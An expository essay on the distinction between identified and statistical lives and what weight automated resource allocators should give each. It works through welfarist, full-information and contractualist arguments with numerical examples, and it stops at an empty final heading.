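# Identified and statistical lives in AI systems that ration scarce resources

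## What identified and statistical lives are

In 1968 the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between an individual life and a statistical life. Economists, psychologists and philosophers still use the distinction in arguments about how much to spend on saving lives. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, and predicted that people would swamp the post office with small coins for her. He thought few people would weep or send money if they heard instead that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and preventable deaths would rise very slightly.

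The girl is an *identified person* because whoever decides about the help can single her out beforehand as the one who will get it. The patients who would die in the run-down hospitals are *statistical people* because nobody can pick them out in advance, and perhaps not afterwards either. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a real case like the girl's. In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours in a Texas well, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations in the months after her rescue. The paper argues that the same resources could save hundreds of lives if spent on preventive care for children. Psychologists call the tendency behind such giving the identifiable victim effect.

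An *allocator* is any person, institution or automated system that decides who receives a scarce resource, such as a donor organ, a hospital bed, a flat or a benefit payment. People who make these decisions often feel a stronger pull to help an identified person than a statistical one. The designers of an automated allocator must decide whether it should favour identified people too, because any rule for sharing out help gives them some weight relative to statistical ones, even if nobody chose that weight.

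Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the idea of a statistical life to a badly chosen weight in a model built by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. From 1949 RAND's analysts used computers to look for the best mix of atomic bombs and bombers for a first strike on the Soviet Union. They compared more than 400,000 configurations and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. Their model gave the crews' lives a weight of zero because the analysts saw no way to put a number on them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists returned to the problem for years.

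Schelling avoided this problem by asking what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death. In Banzhaf's illustration, cleaner air lowers the yearly risk of death by one in 500,000 for each of a million residents, which saves two lives a year on average. "Two statistical lives" can therefore mean two people who would otherwise have died or a million small reductions in risk, and much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means.

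### Levels of identifiability

The standard definition comes from *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015), as quoted in Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*. It describes an inclination to help, and to avoid harming, people "identified as those at high risk of great harm" more readily than people who will suffer, or already suffer, similar harm but have not yet been identified. The definition covers harming as well as helping. It also includes high risk, so it does not separate being identified from being in great danger.

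Identifying a victim in this sense takes very little information, and a rescuer need not know the victim's name. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives the example of Terry Q., who lies injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. The statistical counterpart is the person who, judging by traffic records, will have a similar crash tomorrow. That person may become an identified victim when the crash happens.

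A case based on examples by the philosophers Frances Kamm and Caspar Hare brings out finer differences. Alice and her four friends, Barbara, Cecilia, Dorothea and Eva, are in danger. Without help, Alice and exactly one of her friends will die. A rescuer who knows none of them personally has time either to save Alice or to save whichever friend would have died. Either way, four women live and one dies.

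Alice is identified before the rescuer chooses. If the rescuer saves her, one of the friends dies, and everyone can then see which one. If it is Dorothea, she was a statistical person when the rescuer chose and became identifiable afterwards.

If the rescuer helps the four friends instead, Alice dies, all four survive, and nobody can tell which of them the rescuer saved, for one of two reasons. Perhaps Eva had an undetected condition that would have killed her. Then the rescuer saved Eva, though nobody will ever find out, and Eva is unidentifiable through ignorance. Or perhaps the danger was purely a matter of chance, so that nothing about the women or their surroundings had settled which of them would die. Then there is no fact about whom the rescuer saved, and the beneficiary is a statistical person in the strict sense. Much preventive medicine may be like this. When doctors vaccinate a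 large population, it is reasonable to suppose that no fact settles who would have died without the vaccine.

The term "statistical person" usually covers everyone the decision-maker cannot single out beforehand, whichever of these reasons applies. But the reason makes a practical difference for a data-driven allocator, because a better blood test would have made Eva an identified person, while no test can find someone whom nothing yet distinguishes from others.

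It may also be uncertain whether a potential victim exists at all. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares firing a revolver, with one round in its six chambers, at a person with destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The expected loss is a sixth of a life in both cases, but only in the first is there certainly a person who bears the risk. A hospital that keeps a bed free for an emergency is in a similar position to the second case, since the patient may never come.

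### Shares of a life and the weight *w*

A person's *statistical share* is their contribution to a sum of expected benefits, which is the change in their chance of a benefit multiplied by the size of the benefit. Suppose the benefit is survival and every life counts as 1. Saving Alice raises her chance from 0 to 1, so her share is 1. Each of her four friends already has a three-in-four chance, so helping them raises each chance by 0.25. Their shares also add up to 1, so the two options tie.

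The *identified-person weight*, *w*, is the number of expected statistical lives that an allocator treats as equal to one identified life. At *w* = 1 a life counts the same whether or not anyone can point to it. An allocator with a given *w* favours the identified person when

*w* × (identified person's share) > (sum of the statistical people's shares).

In Stefánsson's main example, one miner is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would pay for safety measures that cut the risk of death by about one percentage point for each of 100 other miners. If the rescue is certain to work and the cut is exactly one point, the trapped miner's share is 1 and the others' shares of 0.01 each also total 1. An allocator with *w* = 1 is therefore indifferent between the two options.

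If *w* is 3, the allocator chooses the rescue unless the safety measures would cover more than 300 miners. If they would cover 250, it saves one miner and forgoes 2.5 expected lives, an average net loss of 1.5 lives each time it makes this choice. The choice also depends on the rescue's chance of success. A rescue that works only half the time saves 0.5 expected lives, which a weight of 3 raises to only 1.5. A high *w* is therefore different from a willingness to attempt hopeless rescues, though an observer could mistake one for the other.

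### What usually comes with identification

The trapped miner differs from the other hundred in several ways. Without help, he is certain to die and will do so within days. The whole danger falls on him, reporters can interview his family, and he is one man. Anyone who feels that he should come first could be responding to any of these differences.

Jenni and Loewenstein separate four differences between typical identified and statistical victims. Identified victims are more vivid, because the public sees their faces and follows their stories. Their deaths are usually certain unless someone acts. They also make up a large proportion of the group at risk. For example, 120 deaths in a year are a small share of the millions of people who fly, but all of the passengers on a plane that carried 120. Finally, the decision about identified victims comes after the event that put them in danger, when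 it is already clear who they are. Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that this difference in timing explains the effect that remains when the other three differences are removed.

A person can be identified without the features that usually accompany identification. Someone known only as a name on a list is identified but not vivid, a named patient with a slow disease is not in urgent need, and a named child on another continent is not near. A group can also be identified. The Chilean government knew who all 33 miners were when it spent between ten and twenty million dollars to rescue them from a collapsed mine in 2010.

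Of the factors that accompany identification, *concentrated risk* is the hardest to separate from it and the one most often confused with it. Risk is concentrated when one or a few people face a large chance of harm, instead of many people each facing a small chance.

| | Risk concentrated on a few | Risk spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified** | A trapped miner who will die without rescue | A hundred miners on a payroll, each facing one extra percentage point of risk |
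| **Not identified** | Carriers of a gene that no available test detects, in whom a vaccine is sure to fail | A million city residents, each with a slightly higher risk of death from dirty air |

The definition of an identified person is hard to apply to a mine's workforce. A manager can name every miner whose risk will fall if the mine becomes safer, but cannot name the one who will live because of it. These miners are identified with respect to the risk but still statistical with respect to the death.

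How to classify the gene carriers depends on what "chance" means. Given their genes, the vaccine is certain to fail for them and certain to work for everyone else, but on the evidence doctors have, every child faces the same small risk. Stefánsson distinguishes evidence-based probabilities from objective ones, and on the evidence-based reading the carriers move into the neighbouring cell, where the risk is spread. Jenni and Loewenstein raise a related worry, writing that it probably makes no sense to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of the whole population.

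### How an automated allocator works

Suppose a city has 50 flats to give out and 400 homeless applicants. An automated allocator for the flats has five parts.

The process starts with *data*: a record for each applicant that lists, say, age, hospital visits and months without a home. Engineers fit a statistical model to the records of past applicants and use it to make a *prediction* for each new one, such as the chance of death within a year. The *priority score*, which sets the applicant's place in the queue, is based on that prediction and often on other things the city cares about, such as children or time spent waiting. The *cut-off* is the line between those who get a flat and those who do not. Here the supply of flats sets it at the fiftieth-highest score. An *exception* is a decision, usually by a person, to depart from the score in a particular case. If a caseworker gives a flat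 to the applicant in 62nd place, the one in 50th does not get one.

How a model ranks applicants can depend on whether it predicts their risk of death or how much a flat would reduce that risk. One applicant's risk of death this year might be 40 per cent without a flat and 38 per cent with one, while a flat would cut another's from 15 per cent to 5. Their statistical shares are 0.02 and 0.10. A score based only on risk ranks the first applicant higher, although a flat would reduce the second's risk by five times as much. Such a score favours concentrated risk without considering who is identified.

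Prediction also moves people along the scale between statistical and identified. *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) describes this scale as a continuum, on which a person's position depends on how much information there is about differences in risk. If ten of 1,000 patients are expected to die and there is no further information, each has a 1 per cent risk. A model might sort them into 20 patients at 40 per cent risk and 980 at about 0.2 per cent. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but eight of them are now expected among just 20 patients, whose records a doctor could read in an afternoon.

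That kind of information can reverse a decision. Hammitt and Treich build on a puzzle from the philosopher John Broome: a project that will kill one unknown worker may pass a cost-benefit test, but the same project fails if everyone knows who will die, because no sum would compensate that person. The effect is milder in their own model. Suppose two people each have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year and wealth of 100, which is worth nothing to them if they die. If a project adds ten percentage points to each person's risk of death, each needs 12.5 in compensation to accept it. If it then turns out that all 20 points fall on one of them, that person needs about 28.6 and the other needs nothing, an average of 14.3. A project worth 13 to each therefore passes the first test and fails the second, though the expected number of deaths is the same. In the usual calculation for a project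 that reduces risk, more information about whose risk will fall lowers the project's value, so Hammitt and Treich do not conclude that cost-benefit analysis always favours identified people.

### Identified to whom

All 400 applicants for the flats have record numbers, which may make them identifiable in law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016), a person is identifiable if someone can pick them out directly or indirectly, and an identification number can be enough. The regulation defines "pseudonymisation" as processing data so that nobody can attribute it to a particular person without additional information, which the holder must keep separately.

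Whether coded data identify a person can depend on who holds them. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that a European agency collected from a failed bank's former shareholders and creditors, then passed in coded form to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data are not personal data in every case and for everyone, because the coding may prevent outsiders from identifying the people who commented. But the agency's duty to inform people about the transfer depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

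The legal test is whether someone can trace a record to a human being. The moral debate about identified lives is about whether the decision-maker can tell, before deciding, that a particular person will be helped or harmed. A record number can be enough to meet the first test but not the second. The city can trace each of its applicants, but if all of them faced the same 1 per cent risk, it could not say which of them a flat would save. Conversely, an analyst who sees a coded row with a 90 per cent predicted risk of death has found someone in grave danger without knowing who it is.

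Within one allocator, the same applicant can be statistical to one participant and identified to another. The officials who choose the scoring rule don't yet know who will apply, so every future applicant is statistical to them. When the software computes the scores, each applicant is a separate row with an estimate. The caseworker who considers an exception for the applicant in 62nd place has met her and heard her story, so that applicant is identified to the caseworker. If the caseworker grants the exception, the applicant in 50th place will lose a flat, but that applicant remains statistical to the caseworker unless she looks up the record.

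## The argument for giving every life the same weight

The caseworker who considers an exception has met the applicant in 62nd place and has not met the one in 50th. Someone who thinks an allocator should ignore that difference can argue from three premises:

1. Each person's life matters equally.
2. Whether a decision-maker can single somebody out beforehand is a fact about what the decision-maker knows, not about the person at risk.
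3. An allocator's reasons for helping one person instead of another should rest on facts about the people affected.

It follows that an identified life and a statistical life count the same when nothing else distinguishes them, so *w* = 1.

Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler took this position in 2009, in a debate about how to divide limited money for AIDS in Africa between prevention and treatment. They wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved" (quoted in Żuradzki 2018, *The normative significance of identifiability*). Suppose a budget could save 100 patients through treatment or 150 people through prevention. With *w* = 1, the money goes to prevention. But equal weight doesn't favour prevention as such, because treatment also makes patients less infectious. If treating the 100 would prevent another 60 deaths among people they would have infected, treatment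 saves 160 lives and should get the money.

Brock and Wikler's opponents replied that putting prevention first would be unfair to the sick even if it saved more lives. One of them, Johann Frick, argued that the sick should be treated first partly because they are identified.

### Whose fact is it?

When the caseworker looks up the record of the applicant in 50th place, the applicant goes from statistical to identified, although nothing about her has changed. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that even a person's chances can depend on how we refer to them. If an undetectable gene makes a vaccine fail, each child has a small risk of failure when we refer to them by name, but failure is certain for a child with the gene when we refer to that same child as a "carrier".

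Identified people often know they are in danger, and an allocator may count their dread as a harm to them. If it does, it should also count the dread of anyone else who feels it, including people it cannot name.

The third premise is easier to resist, since parents may surely favour their own child because of who the child is. Żuradzki accepts that knowing someone matters in personal relations, but denies that a surname, an ID number or a genotype gives a public decision-maker any reason to help one person over another. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, similarly complains that theories that judge a decision by each person's prospects beforehand give moral significance to irrelevant information about identity. Tomi Francis objects that such theories give implausibly high priority to preventing identified harms.

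The premise must allow an allocator to use its own information, since it has to estimate people's chances from something. If a blood test revealed that Alice's friend Eva had the hidden condition, Eva's statistical share would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the other three friends' shares would fall to 0, leaving the total at 1. The test improves the estimate of whom the help would benefit, whereas a weight above 1 adds a bonus to that estimate because Eva has been identified.

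The argument for *w* = 1 needs the premise that equal benefits to different people add up, because equal worth alone does not show that two lives count for more than one. The definition of *w* assumes this premise. The philosopher John Taurek did not think anyone's life was worth less than another's, but in 1977 he denied that numbers alone give a reason to save the larger group. Spiegel (2025) returns to Taurek's question for cases of scarcity and is unsatisfied by the replies that do not appeal to total well-being.

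### Adler's welfarism

*Welfarism* is the family of ethical views that rank outcomes only by how well people's lives go, and welfarists add benefits up. The legal scholar Matthew Adler examined the choice between the two kinds of victim in *Welfarism, Equity, and the Choice Between Statistical and Identified Victims* (2015). His later *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) sets out a full theory of how governments should regulate deadly risks.

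Adler's method starts with a list of the outcomes a policy might have. In each outcome, every person gets a number for their well-being over a whole lifetime. A function *g* transforms these numbers, and the method adds up the results and weights each total by the probability of the outcome. In the form that Voorhoeve gives in a review of Adler's work, this amounts to

value of a policy = sum over outcomes of [probability × sum over people of *g*(lifetime well-being)].

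For a utilitarian, *g* leaves the well-being numbers unchanged. Adler is a *prioritarian*, who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life has gone worse, so his *g* rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. Neither version includes a term for whether anyone can identify the people affected.

The theory does depart from equal weight in another way. Suppose for simplicity that lifetime well-being is the number of years lived and *g* is the square root. Saving a 25-year-old who will then live to 49 raises that person's transformed well-being from 5 to 7. Saving a 64-year-old who will then live to 100 raises it from 8 to 10. The two rescues therefore count equally under the theory, whereas a utilitarian would save the older person, who gains 36 years rather than 24.

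Age matters here in the same way for named and unnamed people. If a safety measure removes a one-percentage-point risk of death for each of 100 such 25-year-olds, its value is 100 × 0.01 × 2 = 2, the same as the value of rescuing one of them from certain death. A welfarist allocator may therefore give lives different weights, but *w* stays at 1 because it compares people who differ only in whether they are identified.

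A rival *ex ante* version of prioritarianism breaks this tie. It applies *g* to each person's expected well-being before the outcome is known, whereas the *ex post* version, which Adler considers better justified, applies *g* to each person's final well-being. In the example, each of the 100 young people expects 48.76 years without the safety measure and 49 with it. The measure's total value falls to about 1.72, while the rescue is still worth 2. To an observer, the allocator would appear to give the trapped person a weight of about 1.17. But the extra weight comes from the concentration of risk on one person and would remain if nobody knew who that person was. Stefánsson, who thinks that a chance of survival matters more to people who have less of it, notes that the ex post version is inconsistent with even a weak principle favouring people with lower chances.

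### Choosing as if fully informed

Another defence of equal weight starts from what a decision-maker would do if fully informed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, develop it with the case of two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines, which both boys would take. The safe one would leave each boy with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). The risky one would give one boy perfect sight (1) and leave the other severely impaired (0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result.

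The risky medicine offers each boy an expected value of 0.825, so it looks better for both. But Teresa cares about the worse off, so if she knew which boy would do badly, she would choose the safe medicine for his sake, whichever boy it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the safe medicine even without knowing. Their *principle of full information* requires you to rank two options a certain way now if you know you would rightly rank them that way in every possible state of the world. In an extended form, it also requires you to be indifferent now if you would be indifferent in every state.

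The extended principle implies *w* = 1 in the case of Alice and her friends. There are four possible states, one for each friend who might be in danger. In one, the rescuer chooses between Alice and Barbara, in another between Alice and Cecilia, and so on. With full information, the rescuer can name both women in each state and has no reason to favour either. The rescuer should therefore be indifferent before knowing which state is actual.

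A harder test is a vaccination case that Żuradzki adapts from Frick. A million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves every child with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 0.999 chance of a complete cure and a 0.001 chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. In a variant, doctors know which 1,000 children vaccine 2 will fail, because those children carry a certain genotype.

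Żuradzki finds that the full-information view favours vaccine 1 in both versions, since someone who knew the outcome would put the dying children first. In the original version there is a minute chance that vaccine 2 kills nobody, so the principle has to be extended slightly to cover that case. A decision-maker who imagines not knowing which child is which, and maximises each child's expected well-being, chooses vaccine 2 in both versions. Both approaches treat identified and statistical children alike but disagree about whether to accept a thousand deaths to spare nearly a million children a disability, so giving every life the same weight does not settle that question.

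Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also apply their reasoning to a real decision. In 2009 a US task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. The women who would die early of undiagnosed cancer were statistical people at the time. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue, more tentatively than in the boys' case, that public officials should not have treated each woman's expected benefit as decisive, because they also have a duty to those who end up worst off.

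Their principle often does not apply. If 100 miners each face an independent one per cent risk of death, a measure that removes the risk has a 37 per cent chance of saving nobody, a 37 per cent chance of saving one miner and a 26 per cent chance of saving more. A fully informed allocator would prefer to rescue the trapped miner in some of these cases and to fund the safety measure in others. Reaching *w* = 1 here requires averaging over the possibilities, as Adler does.

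The philosopher Caspar Hare rejects the verdict on Adam and Bill. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), he argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts can together make up an act that affects a group. If Adam were Teresa's only patient, she could give him the risky medicine without violating Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, and the same is true of Bill. On Hare's view, she may therefore give it to both boys.

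This makes the right choice depend on what the decision-maker knows. Once Teresa learns that Bill is the one who will do badly, the risky medicine no longer has the best expected outcome for him, so Hare's argument no longer supports it. Żuradzki quotes Hare's statement that it "matters whether you know who is who" and disagrees. Anyone who agrees with Hare must reject the idea that an allocator's knowledge affects only its estimates.

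### When no fact settles who would have lived

When people do wrong, they often wrong somebody. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare, 2012) gives the example of someone who ignores an SOS and so wrongs the person who sent it. The paper considers whether people who don't give to charity can console themselves with the thought that no particular person is worse off for it.

The thought is strongest for statistical people in the strict sense, such as Alice's four friends when their danger is pure chance. Hare says that helping them would be quite good for each of the four, whereas saving Alice would be very good for one person. Hare proposes that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects on one person and spread bad effects over several. Both rules favour the identified person in a one-for-one choice like this.

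But Hare also holds that the obligation to aid two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person. That puts the weight *w* below 2, and perhaps only slightly above 1. Żuradzki concludes that Hare's rules would make little practical difference, and adds that they make the right choice of vaccine depend on whether a vaccine fails by chance or because of a gene. A health ministry might never find out why a vaccine fails.

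Someone might take the objection further than Hare does and deny that statistical people have any complaint. Suppose a city declines a measure that would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 10,000 residents from 0.0010 to 0.0008. On average, ten residents die that year instead of eight. If the deaths are purely a matter of chance, there is no fact about which two would have lived, so none of the ten families can truthfully claim that the measure would have saved their relative.

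However, each family can complain that their relative lost a one-in-five chance of surviving. Ten such chances add up to two lives. The objector may answer that these are ten weak complaints that nobody is entitled to add up, but that repeats Taurek's doubt, which does not depend on missing facts.

The objection also fails when the measure would have removed the danger completely. Every child who dies after vaccine 2 would have lived with vaccine 1, so the parents of each have a full complaint. The missing fact is which children would owe their lives to vaccine 1 if the doctors used it.

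The argument also proves too much, because it would deny some identified people a complaint. If a hospital refuses a named patient an operation that had a 50% chance of working, with the outcome purely a matter of chance, and he dies, no fact settles whether he would have lived. On this reasoning, he has no complaint. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, asks more generally whether acts that nobody performs have definite consequences. If they don't, the argument leaves identified people with no complaint in any case.

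Indeterminacy is a problem for the principle of full information, which compares options state by state and so requires each state to determine what would happen under each option. When the danger is pure chance, there may be no such states for Alice's rescuer to consider. Hare has argued in a separate paper that what we have most reason to do can differ from what a fully informed, benevolent observer would want. Adler's sum avoids the problem because it uses only the probabilities of the outcomes under each option, which exist even if nothing determines what would have happened otherwise.

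### What extra weight costs

Suppose an allocator must choose between two uses of the same money. Option A saves one named patient for certain. Option B cuts the risk of death by 0.0002 for each of 10,000 people, which saves two lives in expectation. An allocator that gives an identified life three times the weight of a statistical one (*w* = 3) values A at 3 and B at 2, so it picks A. Over 1,000 such choices, it saves 1,000 people instead of an expected 2,000.

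The loss from a single choice is uncertain. If the 10,000 risks are independent, there is a 13.5 per cent chance that B would have saved nobody. Over 1,000 choices the total is much more predictable, and there is about a 95 per cent chance that B would have saved between 1,910 and 2,090 people. More than 900 additional deaths are then almost certain, so it is hard to dismiss the statistical lives as too hypothetical to weigh against real patients.

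The number of lives lost by giving an identified person extra weight depends on the choices the allocator faces. A weight of 3 does harm only when the alternative would save between one and three expected lives. If the alternatives in 1,000 choices were spread evenly between zero and four expected lives, *w* = 3 would lose 500 lives, *w* = 2 would lose 125 and *w* = 1.1 would lose about one. This loss grows with the square of *w* − 1, so a preference that does little more than break ties loses very few lives.

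A defender of *w* = 3 can accept these figures but object that the argument is circular, because the calculation already gives every expected life the same weight. Equal weight can also be defended without adding up other people's lives. If the named patients and the 10,000 come from the same population of ten million, and nobody yet knows who will fall ill, equal weight gives each resident an extra one-in-10,000 chance of being saved over the 1,000 choices. Everyone then has a selfish reason to want *w* = 1. That reason doesn't apply to a patient already in the ward, who would certainly die under the same rule.

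## Justifying the decision to each person affected

A patient who dies because the hospital spent its money on prevention loses far more than any single resident would have lost if the hospital had treated the patient instead. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, such comparisons determine what is right. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued for *contractualism*, the theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

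Under contractualism, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not on behalf of a group or because it lowers total well-being. To choose between two options, a contractualist finds the strongest individual complaint against each and picks the option whose strongest complaint is weaker. In Scanlon's example, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so the station should interrupt the match however many millions are watching.

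On this view, complaints from different people can't be added together, because nobody suffers the total. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis's point that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, nobody in the room has a pain of 2*x*. For Scanlon, the number of people affected matters only as a tie-breaker. A rescuer who can save either one person or two others from death should save the two, although critics dispute whether a theory that doesn't add complaints together can support even this.

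### Prospects before the outcome is known

Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when nobody knows who will suffer the harm. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a complaint by the person's prospects at the time of the decision, so a 1 per cent risk of death gives someone a complaint 1 per cent as strong as certain death would. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the version that later authors mostly argue about.

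In Frick's mining case, which Suikkanen quotes, a miner called Gareth is trapped in a collapsed shaft and will almost certainly die within days. The money for his rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. If the mine rescues Gareth, each of the others misses out on a reduction in risk of two percentage points. Gareth's complaint against being left to die is about 50 times as strong as any one of theirs, so the mine should rescue him.

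An allocator that added up statistical shares would choose the rescue only if its *w* were above 2. But no fixed *w* describes Frick's theory, because it compares only the largest share on each side. If the mine employed a million people, prevention would save 20,000 lives on average, but the strongest complaint against the rescue would still be about a difference of two percentage points in one person's risk of death.

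Rüger points out that this argument favours an identified person only when that person has a stronger claim than anyone else. Its conclusion would be the same if the manager could name all 100 of the other miners. So it supports giving priority to people in concentrated danger, who are usually also identified.

Frick used the same reasoning against Brock and Wikler's view that HIV prevention should come first. A patient with AIDS will die without drugs, while a prevention campaign has only a small chance of saving any particular healthy person's life. The budget in the earlier example could save either 100 patients or 150 people through prevention. If prevention works by cutting the risk of death by one percentage point for each of 15,000 people, each patient's complaint is 100 times as strong as any healthy person's, so treatment comes first.

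The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed a general conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases but doubts that it can match all of them.

Sometimes the theory recommends taking a risk with people's lives. In Frick's case of the million children, vaccine 1 would leave each child with a paralysed leg, while vaccine 2 would cure all but about one in 1,000, who would die. Rüger puts a healthy life at 10, a life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to each child and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. A doctor who cared only about one child, Ann, would give her vaccine 2, and the same goes for every other child. The doctor can tell the parents of each child who dies that vaccine 2 was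 the best choice for that child at the time.

With vaccine 3, doctors can identify the 1,000 victims in advance. In Frick's terms, "there is someone whom we know will die", whereas with vaccine 2 we know that someone will die. The identified children get 0 instead of the 8 that vaccine 1 would give them, and no doctor could claim to have acted in their interest. Ex ante contractualism therefore ranks vaccine 2 above vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 above vaccine 3, even though about the same number of children die with vaccines 2 and 3.

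Frick concedes that the theory goes too far, because with enough lives at stake the mine should let Gareth die. Frick therefore regards contractualism as one part of the morality of how people treat each other, alongside a concern for everyone's well-being that can override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc and asks what contractualism is still good for if another principle takes over whenever its verdicts look wrong. An engineer who wanted to build Frick's view into an allocator would also have to choose the number of deaths at which the rescue stops being right, because contractualism doesn't supply one.

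### When information changes the complaint

Suppose doctors test all million children and find that a vaccine will fail for exactly 1,000, but a computer fault destroys the list before anyone reads it. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 0.1 per cent risk, so on Frick's view the doctors may use the vaccine. If a technician then restores the list, they may no longer use it. Rüger, who devised this case, objects that nothing about the children or the vaccine has changed.

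Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. Doctors could tell each family that there are reasonable limits to what they can spend on learning more about one child, and that the vaccine will very probably help. This is a good answer when the test is expensive. But an automated allocator that already holds the records might need only a few seconds of computing to find out who will be harmed, and in that case Frick's answer would not justify skipping that check.

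A case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau shows how much harm the discounting can permit. One hundred labourers are about to till a field containing one unexploded mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia from going out in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the mine, so on the ex ante view each has a complaint worth a tenth of yours, and you may leave the mine in place. Moreau thinks the victim's complaint should count in full, since we know there will be a victim even though we don't know who it will be.

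Frick answers with the case of Clara, a child who is choosing between vaccines 1 and 2 for herself alone. If she takes vaccine 2 and is unlucky, she has no complaint. It would be odd if she gained one merely because a million other children took it too. The comparison suits the vaccine case better than the field case, where the mine already lies in one particular labourer's path.

Scanlon's own early objection to the ex ante view was that it seems to allow terrible rules. Under one such rule, doctors would pick a few people at random for painful and dangerous experiments. Before the selection, everyone might expect to gain, because the medical advances are valuable and the chance of being picked is tiny. Frick's *decomposition test* rules this out by requiring each separate action in a procedure to be justifiable to each person at the time somebody performs it. The rule fails this test because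 an unwilling subject's prospects are terrible when the doctors begin the experiment.

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) applies the test to a wartime story that may not be true. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, three out of four pilots died on their missions. The base rejected an alternative plan in which half of the pilots, chosen by lot, would carry extra bombs instead of the fuel to return, and the rest would not have to fly those missions. Before the draw, the plan would have cut each pilot's risk of death from 75 per cent to 50. After the draw, the commanders would have been sending half of the pilots to certain death.

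The test also threatens the argument that everyone has a selfish reason to want *w* = 1 before anyone knows who will fall ill. A hospital that turns away a dying patient has to justify the refusal at that moment, when the patient's earlier interest in the rule no longer applies. This protects the patient, but a city that applied the test to every refusal would give all its residents a lower chance of survival than equal weight would.

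### Numbers that return through probability

Rüger's main objection is that ex ante contractualism adds up harms after all. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, permanently disfiguring the people inside with splinters. If you refuse to choose, he kills everyone. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5.

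If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Shooting at the heavy boxes then gives each hostage an expected value of 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52, while shooting at the ordinary box gives each 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. An ex ante contractualist must therefore let the villain kill one person to spare the other 25 a much smaller injury.

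The verdict depends on the number of hostages. With fewer than 20 people in the heavy boxes, the calculation favours sparing the person in the ordinary one. With exactly 20 it is a tie, and with more than 20 it favours killing that person. Yet nobody's injury gets worse as the villain adds hostages. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, because extra hostages improve each person's own odds. All 26 would choose the shot at the ordinary box, but one of them would do so only because the boxes are opaque. Whether the charge succeeds depends on whether a preference based on ignorance can justify a death.

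Repeating a small risk raises a related difficulty. In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) concludes that two plausible claims are inconsistent: that it is wrong to cure many headaches rather than save a life, and that it is fine to cure someone's headache at a tiny risk of killing them. Suppose a headache pill carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each dose looks acceptable, but ten million doses will kill about ten people to cure everyone else's headaches.

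Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses a risk-based argument to conclude that no version of *partial aggregation* is adequate. Partial aggregation is a popular compromise on which enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of migraines can. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without risk. Wu argues that partial aggregation really conflicts with principles about how choices made at different times must fit together, and that those principles are false.

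If Wu is right, each decision in a series can be acceptable even though it would be wrong to choose the whole result at once. This defence is awkward for an automated allocator, because someone chooses the rule once and the software may then apply it a million times. Francis keeps partial aggregation but holds that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. With enough miners, that would favour prevention over saving Gareth without a separate principle.

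### Judging by the outcome

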